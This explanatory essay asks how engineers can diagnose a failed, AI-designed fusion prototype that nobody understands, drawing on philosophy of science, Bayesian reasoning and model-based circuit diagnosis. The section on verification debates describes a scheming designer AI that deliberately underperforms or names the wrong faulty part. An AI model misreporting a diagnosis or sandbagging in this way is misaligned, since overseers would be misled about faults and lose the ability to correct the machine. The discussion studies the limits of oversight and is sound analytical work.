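# Finding out why an AI-designed machine failed its test when no one understands the design

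## The argument: a test gives a verdict, but a repair needs a cause

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine does not do what it should. When engineers diagnose faults in cars, aircraft, power stations and computer chips, somebody usually understands how the machine works. But an AI system that designs hardware may produce a design that meets every target in simulation and that no person can explain. If the finished machine then fails its test, the people who built it know that something is wrong but may have no idea what.

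Testing is the usual way to deal with distrust of the designing AI (the AI system that produced the design under test). People who cannot follow the design, and who doubt the AI's competence or honesty, can still build the machine and measure whether it works. If it fails, however, they need a diagnosis to repair it, which is a statement of which part, assumption or condition caused the failure. The designing AI may be the only party able to offer one, so they may have to rely on its word after all, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

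### A fusion prototype that falls short

Suppose an AI designs a fusion prototype. The machine and all its numbers are inventions, but the physics is ordinary. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and releases energy. The fuel has to be extremely hot first, so the machine must put heat in before it gets much out. The gain, written Q, compares the two:

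Q = fusion power released ÷ heating power put into the fuel

At Q = 1 the fuel releases as much power as the heaters deliver to it. A power station needs a good deal more, because its heaters, magnets and pumps draw electricity and because turning heat into electricity wastes much of it. The designing AI predicted a gain of 10: with 20 megawatts of heating, 200 megawatts of fusion power. On the day of the test the heaters deliver their 20 megawatts and the instruments read 40. The gain is 2. (All of these figures are invented.)

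Fusion fuel also heats itself, which makes the shortfall harder to interpret. When deuterium and tritium fuse, about a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which a magnetic machine can hold inside the fuel until it has given up its energy as heat. A neutron carries off the rest. The total heating is therefore the heater power multiplied by (1 + Q/5). On the invented figures, the planned heating was 60 megawatts, 20 from the heaters and 40 from helium. At a gain of 2, the fuel gets only 28. It will probably be colder than planned whatever the original fault, so a low temperature does little to distinguish one cause from another. The size of the shortfall doesn't reveal the size of the fault either, because a small early loss reduces fusion, which reduces the heating and so reduces fusion further.

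Four kinds of fault could lie behind the reading of 2:

- *Instrument fault*: the machine works but the measurement is wrong. The prototype really does release 200 megawatts, and a badly calibrated neutron detector registers a fifth of them.
- *Build fault*: the machine differs from its design. One magnet coil sits a few millimeters out of place.
- *Operating fault*: the machine matches its design, but the operators ran it outside the intended conditions, perhaps with too little tritium in the fuel.
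- *Design fault*: the builders and operators did everything the specification asked, and the specification or the physics behind it is wrong.

The remedies have almost nothing in common. A technician can recalibrate a detector without knowing anything about the design. A design fault is harder to fix when no one understands the design, but it can start in the simulation software, which people can check against known answers. TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* reports that in September 2026 Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland, with help from an OpenAI model, published exact solutions for the magnetic fields that hold fusion fuel in place. A second team then used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to extend them to less symmetrical fields. A program that calculates such fields ought to reproduce the exact solutions. If it does not, engineers have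 found an error without consulting the designing AI.

### The argument in six steps

1. Tests let people judge a design that they do not understand.
2. A failed test shows only that something is wrong.
3. To repair the machine, people need a diagnosis.
4. To reach a diagnosis, they need knowledge of the design.
5. The designing AI holds that knowledge.
6. So people have to trust the designing AI after all.

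None of these steps is silly, and every one of them is open to doubt.

| Step | A reason to doubt it | Where the doubt comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A machine can pass its test and still hide a danger | Wentworth's fusion generator story, below |
| 2 | A well-instrumented test records far more than pass or fail | *First step: establish what the failed test shows* |
| 3 | Engineers can change or discard a design without explaining its failure | *Repair the design, change it or start again* |
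| 4 | A list of parts and connections may be enough, or even less than that; against this, experts have struggled with machines that they designed themselves | *Locating the fault with a description of the design*; *Locating the fault without a model of the design*; *How long it took to explain real fusion machines that fell short* |
| 5 | The AI's account may be wrong, or the AI may have no account to give | *What the designing AI's own explanation is worth* |
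| 6 | People can test an explanation | *Testing the explanation instead of trusting it* |

### How near the situation is

AI agents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already design target capsules for laser fusion, though only in simulation. X-rays burn off a capsule's outer layer, which drives shock waves inward through a shell of frozen deuterium and tritium. The gas at the center collapses into a hot spot, which ignites the compressed fuel around it. A designer chooses the materials and thicknesses of the layers and the shape of the X-ray pulse. Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, gave this job to a group of language-model agents. The agents could run the laboratory's physics code and train a fast emulator on the results, typically from about 3,000 simulations. They looked at the emulator's plots,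 reasoned about what had helped, and tried 20 new capsules per round. By the ninth round, all 20 exceeded the ignition threshold.

A failed capsule from this system would not be very mysterious, because people wrote the physics code and chose which dimensions the agents could vary, and the design comes out as a short list of those dimensions. The number of designs may become the larger obstacle. Jon Belof, who leads the project, told NEI Magazine that agents could in principle pursue hundreds or thousands of design concepts at once, compared with the three or four that people manage now. Nobody will study a thousand concepts closely enough to know each one's weak points.

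*When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes a plan at Los Alamos National Laboratory to use an AI model in real experiments. The physicist Radha Bahukutumbi and colleagues have trained a language model named Prospero on 1.3 million documents about laser fusion and related research. In the final trial, Prospero will design a novel experiment, and scientists will carry it out and then ask the model to improve the result. That last step is the same situation as the fusion prototype, in which people have a laboratory result and turn to the designer for a better one. Bahukutumbi still expects fusion research to rely on human expertise, and calls the model an assistant.

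Chip design is further along. OpenAI reports that its models rewrote circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI, and estimates that the changes cut circuit area by about 13% in one main unit and 10% in another. The changes were confirmed in the manufactured chips. A model's rewrites also brought gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area on a flagship graphics processor from the chipmaker AMD, which has sent a design with some of the rewrites for manufacturing. Engineers hardly need to trust the model, because it has to run each rewrite through verification tools from the company Synopsys, which establish that the new circuit behaves as the old one did. If the two behave differently, engineers can compare them without knowing why the model's version is smaller. They can't do this with a failed fusion prototype, because no earlier version reaches a gain of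 10.

OpenAI also had models design whole processor cores from written requirements, and it gave a score of zero to any core that failed its checks. That is sensible when another attempt takes about 112,000 tokens of model output, but less so when the failed design is a building-sized machine full of magnets.

Designs that people cannot follow already exist. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University, whose group uses AI to lay out wireless chips, said of the results: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a similar case at LIGO, the pair of detectors that measure gravitational waves. Rana Adhikari of Caltech and colleagues had software search for a better detector layout. The first outputs were too messy to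 read. Even after the team cleaned them up, it took months to understand that the best design used an extra three-kilometer ring to circulate the light before it left the instrument. The idea probably went back to theoretical work that Russian physicists had done decades earlier on reducing quantum noise. No one had tried it in an experiment.

The LIGO case supports step 1, since the physicists could see from its calculated performance that the layout was good long before they could say why. It fits step 5 badly, because the software was an optimizer that adjusted a layout until a score improved, and it contained no explanation that anyone could ask for. The relevant knowledge was in the old theory, and people had to find it themselves. Mario Krenn, who created the software, now works on making such designs easier to read. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions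 for unusual experiments in quantum physics* explains that his newer system writes code in a language researchers know, and that each program generates a family of related experiments, which makes their common idea visible. A language model such as Prospero differs from both systems because it will always produce an explanation on request, though that explanation may have nothing to do with how the design came about.

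### Is checking easier than producing?

Step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. People need not take a claim on trust if they can check it, so much depends on how hard it is to check work they could not have done themselves. AI safety researchers disagree about this, and have mostly debated it as part of a larger question, whether people can safely hand the problem of controlling AI to AI.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (John Wentworth, 2022) makes the pessimistic case. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again until it works. Wentworth collects ways this loop can break. One is that people cannot tell what the problem is. In his example, a medieval lord is at war with someone who knows about gunpowder. The lord watches the enemy's technologist run water through a heap of dung over a cloth, then mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. To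 the lord, this looks like a strange ceremony. An AI adviser could tell him that the powder will explode, but a second could tell him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar, and he has no easy way to decide between them. Letting the two argue does not help, because he lacks the background to judge the arguments. He could try the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives at home, following a procedure he does not understand from an AI that may not be friendly.

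The lord does not yet know that he has a problem. Engineers with a failed prototype are better off, because their meter reads 2 and they know the machine has failed. But they resemble the lord when they have to judge explanations. If one AI blames a magnet coil and another blames the theory of heat loss, and both argue from plasma physics that the engineers cannot follow, the engineers cannot use the meter reading to decide which AI to believe. To "see what goes wrong" can mean noticing that the machine has failed or finding out what failed in it, and a test by itself guarantees only the noticing.

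Wentworth has a fusion story as well, and it concerns a different problem. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works exactly as advertised, and its inventor shares the plans with the world. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb. It could. This machine passes its test, so there is nothing to diagnose, and the missing thing is a question that no one asked. The story counts against step 1, if step 1 means that a test can establish everything worth knowing about a design. It leaves the rest of the argument alone. (One commenter objected that it is really about dangerous technology spreading to everybody, which could happen even with a perfectly well-behaved AI.)

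Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Many people believe otherwise because of NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are quick to check but often seem hard to find. But NP is by definition the class of problems with easily checked solutions, so the lesson is nearly circular. Wentworth gives a counterexample: anyone can write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

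Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks that in practically every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. In a comment on the halting post, he says that a person who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Wentworth answers that this works when the program is confusing by accident, but fails against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the checker. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano replies that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one once somebody points to the hole.

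This distinction is the most useful part of the exchange for the fusion prototype, because a diagnosis is a flaw that somebody has pointed out. If Christiano is right about such claims, people can use the designing AI's knowledge without relying on its honesty. But claims about the machine are harder to check than claims about software, for two reasons. First, breaking in through a security hole proves the flaw is real and matters, but a misplaced coil can be real and easy to measure and still have nothing to do with the missing 160 megawatts. Second, Christiano's claim is about correct reports, and engineers do not know beforehand which reports are correct. To rule out a wrong one, they may have to take the machine apart.

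Another commenter objected that an AI pointing out one flaw after another never lets people conclude that no flaws remain. This objection is serious for a security team but less serious for the prototype, since the engineers can stop when the gain reaches 10, provided gain is all they care about.

Wentworth was not persuaded, and argued that people should take little comfort from never having seen an uncheckable flaw, because they would not have noticed one. Christiano responded by looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. The entries Christiano had examined were fairly easy for laypeople to recognize as malicious once someone had pointed out the trick. This is decent evidence about code, which anyone can rerun for free, but weaker evidence about plasma.

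Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about research where experiments give feedback, and sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, they only check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, and people have a good record of this. In conceptual work, such as philosophy, they can do little but think about it, and their record is much poorer. Carlsmith is writing about AI safety research, but these categories fit the prototype well. Gain is a number that should go up. A diagnosis is a hypothesis in normal science, which is harder to judge than a number but much easier to judge than philosophy. The lord had neither the theory nor a safe experiment, but a fusion laboratory has a fair amount of both.

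Carlsmith adds that all this gets harder if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly working toward its own ends. People then need stricter standards of evaluation, because the AI may be trying to exploit whatever they fail to check. It may also deliberately do worse work than it could. The AI that designed the prototype might know which part is at fault but name a different one, or say that it cannot tell. Experiments can expose a false answer without getting the AI to give the true one.

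*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) continues the dispute by replying to Wentworth's essay on whether careful trial and error could produce an AI that reliably accepts correction. It guesses the chance at about 11% and argues that poor odds are different from certain failure. In the comments, Wentworth objects to the thinking behind such hopes. People who cannot observe what they want to know measure a proxy instead, and very often they are not measuring what they think they are. Wentworth thinks they should ignore the proxy altogether. That seems too strong for a machine whose detectors engineers can recalibrate and whose test they can repeat. Still, the warning applies to the reading of 2 before it applies to any explanation. If the neutron detector is at fault, the designing AI could give a truthful and complete account of the plasma, and the engineers would still be looking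 in the wrong place.

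## First step: establish what the failed test shows

Nobody can get from a set of drawings to a meter reading without assuming other things as well. The predicted gain of 10 depends on four assumptions: the specification and the physics behind it are right (D), the builders followed the specification (B), the operators ran the machine as intended (O), and the instruments read correctly (I). The argument runs:

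- If D, B, O and I are all true, the instruments will show a gain of 10.
- The instruments show a gain of 2.
- Therefore at least one of D, B, O and I is false.

Each of the four kinds of fault makes one of these assumptions false. From the failed test alone, we can deduce that at least one assumption is false, but not which one or how many.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem early in the twentieth century, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. One of his examples was Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment showed that it travels more slowly. Arago, the physicist who had proposed the comparison, seems to have thought that this refuted the particle theory. Duhem disagreed, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water pushes and pulls on the particles,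 and physicists could have changed those assumptions instead of giving up the theory that light is made of particles.

W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extends the point from physics to all knowledge. Quine argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs or, as a last resort, dismiss a contrary observation as a hallucination. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

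In practice, a failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the theory or some other assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. This time the theory was wrong, and there was no satisfactory explanation until Einstein.

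Still, both puzzles were solved. The encyclopedia distinguishes evidence that is insufficient at present from evidence that could never be sufficient. The engineers' trouble is mostly of the first sort, because they can take more measurements and, up to a point, take the machine apart. Duhem thought physicists resemble a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to work from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine the wheels of a stopped watch one by one. Engineers with a fusion prototype resemble both. They can measure a magnet coil by itself, but the hot fuel exists only while the magnets, heaters and fuel supply are all working together.

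### Sharing out the blame

Some assumptions deserve more suspicion than others, and probability theory offers a way to say how much more. Suppose that before the test the engineers put the chance of an instrument fault at 5%, a build fault at 20%, an operating fault at 10% and a design fault at 30%. Suppose also that the faults are independent, so that the presence of one makes no other likelier, and that any one of them is enough to fail the test. (These figures are invented, like all the others for the prototype.) The machine passes only if it has none of the four:

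0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.479

So it had a 48% chance of passing and a 52% chance of failing. Once it has failed, Bayes's rule gives the new probability of each fault. Because every fault is certain to cause failure, the rule takes a very simple form:

P(fault, given failure) = P(fault) ÷ P(failure)

| Fault | Before the test | Calculation | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 5% | 0.05 ÷ 0.521 | 10% |
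| Build | 20% | 0.20 ÷ 0.521 | 38% |
| Operating | 10% | 0.10 ÷ 0.521 | 19% |
| Design | 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.521 | 58% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because faults can occur together. An instrument fault alone has probability 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.025. The same calculation gives 0.120 for a build fault alone, 0.053 for an operating fault alone and 0.205 for a design fault alone, so the probability of exactly one fault is 0.403. The probability of at least one fault is 0.521, which leaves 0.118 for two or more. About 23% of cases with any fault (0.118 ÷ 0.521) therefore have more than one.

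The failure multiplied every probability by about 1.9, so their order didn't change. A design fault is the most likely explanation afterward only because the engineers thought it most likely beforehand. Someone who trusted the designing AI more might have started with a 5% chance of a design fault instead of 30%. The same failure, with the same reading of 2, would then raise that chance to only 14%, and a build fault would be the most likely explanation, at 57%. So trust in the designing AI can affect the diagnosis before the AI has offered any explanation.

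The philosopher Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, worked out how blame divides in general. Call the hypothesis under test *h*, and everything else that the prediction needs *a*. If the two are independent and the test refutes the combination, then

P(*h* after the failure) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*)) ÷ (1 − P(*h*) × P(*a*))

For the prototype, let *h* be "the design is sound", with probability 0.70, and let *a* be "the instruments, build and operation are all sound", with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684. The formula gives a 42% chance that the design is sound, which agrees with the table's 58% chance that it is faulty. The surer the engineers are of *a*, the more likely it is that the design is at fault. They can therefore learn a good deal about a design they do not understand by checking everything else. If those checks raised P(*a*) from 0.684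 to 0.96, the chance that the design is sound would drop from 42% to 9%.

Strevens's formula and the table use only the fact that the combination is false, so the table would be the same if the reading were 9 instead of 2. But the size of the drop is also evidence. Ordinary detector drift could easily turn 10 into 9, but it is unlikely to remove four-fifths of the signal, as a wrong setting could.

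The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian approach does not solve Duhem's problem. In Mayo's view, scientists often solve it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses (here, I and B) separately, without needing to measure anyone's degree of belief. The objection has some force for a machine that is the first of its kind, since there are no records of similar prototypes from which to estimate the 30%. But it hardly changes what the engineers should do next, because a Bayesian would also use separate tests to raise P(*a*).

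The arithmetic helps the engineers decide when to stop looking for faults. If they find a misplaced coil that is bad enough to explain the whole shortfall, the failure no longer counts against the design, and the chance of a design fault falls from 58% back to its starting value of 30%. With that risk remaining, they still need to fix the coil and run the machine again. The faults may not be independent, though, because a strange geometry could be harder to specify, build and measure. In that case, faults would occur together more often than 23% of the time.

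### Troubleshooting and theory formation

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) distinguishes two ways to respond to a mismatch between a thing and a model of it. In troubleshooting, people assume that the model is right and attribute every mismatch to a broken part, as a mechanic does with a stalled car. In theory formation, they assume that the thing is right and revise the model to fit it. Astronomers puzzling over Mercury's orbit should have been doing this, because the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

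Both presumptions are usually safe. The mechanic knows that thousands of cars built to the same plans run well, and a planet has no design to depart from. Neither presumption is safe for the fusion prototype. People built it from drawings and may have built it wrong. No copy of it has ever worked, so nobody can presume that the design is right either. De Kleer and Williams describe troubleshooting a circuit as asking why "a correctly designed piece of equipment" fails to work, but nobody knows whether the prototype was correctly designed.

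Choosing the wrong job could waste years. Engineers who keep troubleshooting when the design is bad will replace coils that work, and physicists who start with theory formation may revise plasma physics to explain a fault caused by a loose cable. It is sensible to troubleshoot first. If the engineers can establish that the readings are sound, that the machine matches its specification and that it ran under the intended conditions, they can presume that the machine is not at fault and attribute any remaining mismatch to the design.

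### The first checks

NASA instructs its engineers to stop when a test result differs from what they expected, write a report, and work out whether the product or the test was at fault, if possible while the test set-up is still intact. This is good advice for a fusion laboratory, because once a technician has adjusted a heater or opened the vessel, it may be impossible to tell what state the machine was in when the gain was 2.

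A good deal of evidence is available before anyone touches the machine, because the test produces records as well as a verdict. The second step of the argument for trusting the AI, that a failed test shows only that something is wrong, is true of the verdict but not of the records. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an out-of-date estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late, and engineers need evidence from the components concerned to tell which. The prototype's logs should likewise hold the heater power, magnet currents and fuel density at every moment of the run. If one magnet current dropped halfway through, the engineers can start by investigating that.

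After that, the easiest check is to *repeat the run*, provided that nothing suggests a second attempt would do damage. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists what may be wrong when an observation conflicts with a prediction: the hypothesis, an auxiliary assumption, the implementation, the instrument, the sample, the analysis, or nothing more than chance. The paper calls this the practical form of the Duhem-Quine problem. Repeating the run is a good test for chance. It can also reveal an intermittent fault, which matters because de Kleer and Williams's method assumes there are none. If the second run gives a gain of 2 again, the engineers have learned little, but if it gives 9 at the same settings, something in the machine or its instruments is varying.

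They may even become too confident, as physicists did in 2011. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos (particles that pass through rock almost unhindered) arriving from the CERN laboratory about 730 kilometers away. In September the team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which relativity forbids. Two months later the team repeated the measurement with a modified beam to remove one possible source of error, and the neutrinos still arrived early. Symmetry's *Faster-than-light neutrino measurement withstands new test* (2011) quotes the president of Italy's nuclear physics institute as "more confident in the result", though he added that measurements elsewhere would have to settle the question.

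The new run had changed the beam, but the fault was in the timing equipment. The physicist Matt Strassler (2012) explains in *Denouement* that an optical fiber in the main timing system was not screwed in properly and that OPERA's main clock was drifting. The fiber had the larger effect, and according to Physics World it would by itself have produced a much bigger error, perhaps big enough for the team to find the result implausible. The clock's drift partly canceled the fiber's effect, which made the wrong result more believable.

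Confirming this took a different instrument, so the second check is to *compare independent instruments*. LVD, another detector at Gran Sasso, sits about 160 meters from OPERA. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compares the times at which the two detectors registered 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had crossed both almost horizontally. The comparison showed that OPERA's timing had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between one period and another. It did not depend on neutrinos from CERN or on knowing the distance to CERN. Once the OPERA team had corrected its timing, the neutrinos no longer appeared faster than light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, give a final difference of 6.5 nanoseconds from light's travel time, which is within the measurement error.

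On the prototype, engineers could check the neutron detector against metal foils that become radioactive when neutrons strike them. They could also measure the heat in the cooling water, where nearly all the heating power and fusion power ends up in a long enough run. The total would be 20 + 200 = 220 megawatts at the predicted gain of 10, and 20 + 40 = 60 megawatts at a gain of 2 (invented figures again). These totals would be hard to confuse, and the check relies on the conservation of energy, so engineers could use it without knowing why the magnets have the shape they do. Since gain is the ratio of fusion power to heating power, they would also need a second measurement of the heater power.

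King points out that nature, unlike people in business or politics, does not try to deceive anyone. This is an advantage of checking water temperatures over checking explanations, but only if the engineers chose the instruments themselves. If the designing AI specified the detectors and wrote the software that interprets their readings, comparing two of those detectors does not provide a check that is independent of the AI.

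The third check is to *compare the machine with its drawings*. Surveyors can measure where each coil sits, inspectors can examine welds and confirm materials, and physicists can map the magnetic field with no fuel in the vessel, as they did at Wendelstein 7-X, a fusion machine in Germany. They can do all this without understanding the design, though interpreting the results sometimes requires that understanding. A machine of this size will differ from its drawings in many places, and most of the differences will be harmless. The specification may state how large an error is acceptable, but it was written by the AI that designed the machine. Engineers could instead enter the coils' measured positions into the simulation and see whether the predicted gain falls. If it stays near 10, either the misplacements are harmless or the simulation, which is itself in doubt, is wrong about them.

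Last, the engineers *confirm the operating conditions* by comparing the logs and fuel samples with the specification. They can do this without knowing why the design needs those conditions. Some basic physics also helps them judge whether a departure matters. At a fixed temperature and density, fusion power is proportional to the deuterium fraction multiplied by the tritium fraction. An even mixture gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only a fifth of the fuel is tritium, the product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the fuel releases 64% of the power that an even mixture would, and the loss of self-heating then reduces this further. This check will miss any condition left out of the specification, such as how clean the vessel walls must be. An omission like that would count as a design fault, since the operators followed the specification.

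### What is left when the checks find nothing

On the invented figures, 42% of failures happen to a machine whose design is sound. In those cases, the four checks have a fair chance of leading to a repair without anyone understanding the design or asking the designing AI about it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, took a similar view of such faults. Its *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* gives the mildest of three grades to failures that come from test equipment, operators or poor workmanship at the initial test, provided that engineers correct the cause and the hardware then passes the test it failed. A second scale grades how well people understand the cause and how much they trust the fix, with the worst grade for an unknown cause and an uncertain fix.

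A prototype that passes every check and still shows a gain of 2 would get that worst grade. Suppose the checks together catch 90% each of instrument, build and operating faults, and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, P(*a*) rises to about 0.96, and the chance of a design fault rises from 58% to 91%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the build, since there is still a 7% chance that the inspectors missed a fault there.

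But 91% is the probability of a kind of fault, and engineers need to know where the fault is to repair the machine. The AI may have given one coil the wrong shape, underestimated how fast heat leaks out of the fuel, or relied on a simulation that is inaccurate at high temperatures. NASA treats whether engineers built a product right and whether they built the right product as separate questions. Comparing the machine with its specification answers only the first, so it won't reveal a fault in the design.

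## Locating the fault with a description of the design

To look for a fault inside the machine, engineers need some description of what should be happening there. Two papers, written independently and published in the same 1987 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, showed that a limited description is enough. Their method, now called model-based diagnosis, uses a list of parts, a statement of what each part should do and how the parts connect, and whatever measurements people have taken. It finds every set of faulty parts that could have produced those measurements. Engineers don't need to know why the combination of parts works. If the method works on an AI's designs, then step 4 of the argument for trusting the AI, which says that people need knowledge of the design to reach a diagnosis, is too strong.

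### From a wrong reading to a list of candidates

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, states the problem in logic. The theory has three ingredients:

- the *system description*, a set of statements about how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect
- the *components*, a finite list of the parts that might be faulty
- the *observations*, which are also statements, such as "the output is 10"

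The description of each part's behavior applies only if the part is normal. For example, a normal multiplier's output is the product of its inputs. The description can omit what a broken multiplier does. If the observations contradict the description when people assume that every part is normal, they have to drop that assumption for some parts. Reiter's rule is to drop it for no more parts than necessary to remove the contradiction.

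Reiter calls the resulting set of parts a "diagnosis", and de Kleer and Williams call it a "minimal candidate". The second term is less misleading, because the set doesn't include any reason why the parts failed.

Both papers work through the same small circuit, in which three multipliers feed two adders. The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Part | What it should do | Expected value |
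|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Someone measures the two outputs and gets F = 10 and G = 12. The values X, Y and Z are inside the circuit, and nobody has measured them yet.

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a *conflict*, and {A1, M1, M2} is the first.

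Working backward from F = 10 gives another conflict, which is easy to miss because G is correct. If M1 works, X is 6, and if A1 also works, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 also works, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so these four components cannot all be working, and {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict.

A candidate has to include at least one part from every conflict, since otherwise it would leave some contradiction standing. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Reiter proved that the minimal candidates are exactly the minimal hitting sets, the ones from which nobody can remove a part without missing a conflict. For the circuit, they take only a moment to find:

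- A1 belongs to both conflicts, so {A1} is enough by itself.
- M1 also belongs to both, so {M1} is enough.
- M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it needs a partner from the other conflict. Pairing it with A1 or M1 would be wasteful, since each of those is enough alone. That leaves {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

Each pair is possible because its two errors can cancel in G. For example, if M2 puts out 4 instead of 6, and M3 puts out 8 instead of 6, then F = 6 + 4 = 10 and G = 4 + 8 = 12. M2 alone is ruled out because its error would have shown up in G as well as in F.

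This can be done by hand for five parts, but a large machine needs a program, and the program can also be faulty. Reiter's procedure for finding minimal hitting sets discarded branches of its search to save work. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that it could discard a branch that held a valid answer. Their corrected version keeps all the answers. The error did not affect Reiter's theory, and *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still takes its definition of diagnosis from his paper.

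### Choosing where to measure

Logic alone rules out few possibilities, even though the list of minimal candidates is short. Any larger set that contains a minimal candidate is also possible, since a circuit with a broken A1 may have a broken M3 too. Five parts make 32 possible sets of faulty parts, counting the empty one, and the two readings eliminate only five of them.

De Kleer and Williams wrote a program, the General Diagnostic Engine, that adds probabilities. Suppose that each part has a 1% chance of being faulty and that parts fail independently. A particular single fault then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴ before anyone takes a reading, and a particular pair has 0.01² × 0.99³, which is 99 times smaller. Dividing each by the total for all 27 surviving sets gives the chances after the readings:

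| Faulty parts | Before the readings | After F = 10 and G = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 only | 0.0096 | 47.8% |
| M1 only | 0.0096 | 47.8% |
| A2 and M2 | 0.000097 | 0.5% |
| M2 and M3 | 0.000097 | 0.5% |
| Any of the other 23 sets | | 3.4% |

(This treats every surviving set as equally likely to produce the readings it allows. De Kleer and Williams found that the shortcut rarely changes how many measurements people need.)

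So the circuit almost certainly has a fault in A1 or M1, and the next measurement should distinguish between them. If only A1 is faulty, X is 6. If only M1 is faulty, X must be 4, because Y is 6 and A1 has correctly added X and Y to get 10. Y and Z are 6 in both cases, so measuring either one would give almost no information about which component is faulty.

With hundreds of parts the best point to measure is harder to spot, and the program finds it by calculating *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

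H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 it comes in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The best measurement is the one expected to leave the least entropy behind. De Kleer and Williams show that the expected entropy after measuring a quantity x is

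H + Σ p(x = vₖ) log p(x = vₖ) + p(U) log m

where the vₖ are the values x might have, m is how many such values there are, and p(U) is the total probability of the candidates that predict no value for x. The first term is the same whichever quantity the engineers measure, and in this circuit the last is close to zero. The middle term decides the matter. It is always negative or zero, and it is lowest when the possible outcomes are equally likely.

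| Measure | Likely outcomes | Middle term, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 (50%) or 4 (49%) | −1.0 |
| Y | 6 (99%) or 4 (1%) | −0.08 |
| Z | 6 (99.5%) or 8 (0.5%) | −0.04 |

Measuring X gives about as much information as seeing the result of a coin toss, and more than ten times as much as measuring Y. If X is 4, M1 must be faulty, and there is a 96% chance that it is the only faulty part. If X is 6, there is a 94% chance that A1 is the only faulty part.

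The paper's own worked example shows that a diagnosis rated at 94% can be wrong. Two parts are broken: M2 puts out 4, and A2 adds 2 too many. The outputs are still 10 and 12, and X is 6, so A1 alone reaches 94.2% although it is working perfectly. De Kleer and Williams suggest that people might stop measuring when a candidate reaches about 90%, which here would have meant replacing a working adder. Two more measurements correct the diagnosis. Y is 4, which proves that M2 is faulty, and Z is 6, which makes A2 and M2 the most likely pair at 97%. De Kleer and Williams do say that the threshold should be higher when a wrong diagnosis is expensive, as it would be for a magnet coil that takes months to replace.

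### How much understanding this takes

The circuit computes AC + BD and CE + BD. Nobody needed to know what these numbers were for to find the fault. The search would be the same if they were the areas of two floors or the prices of two orders.

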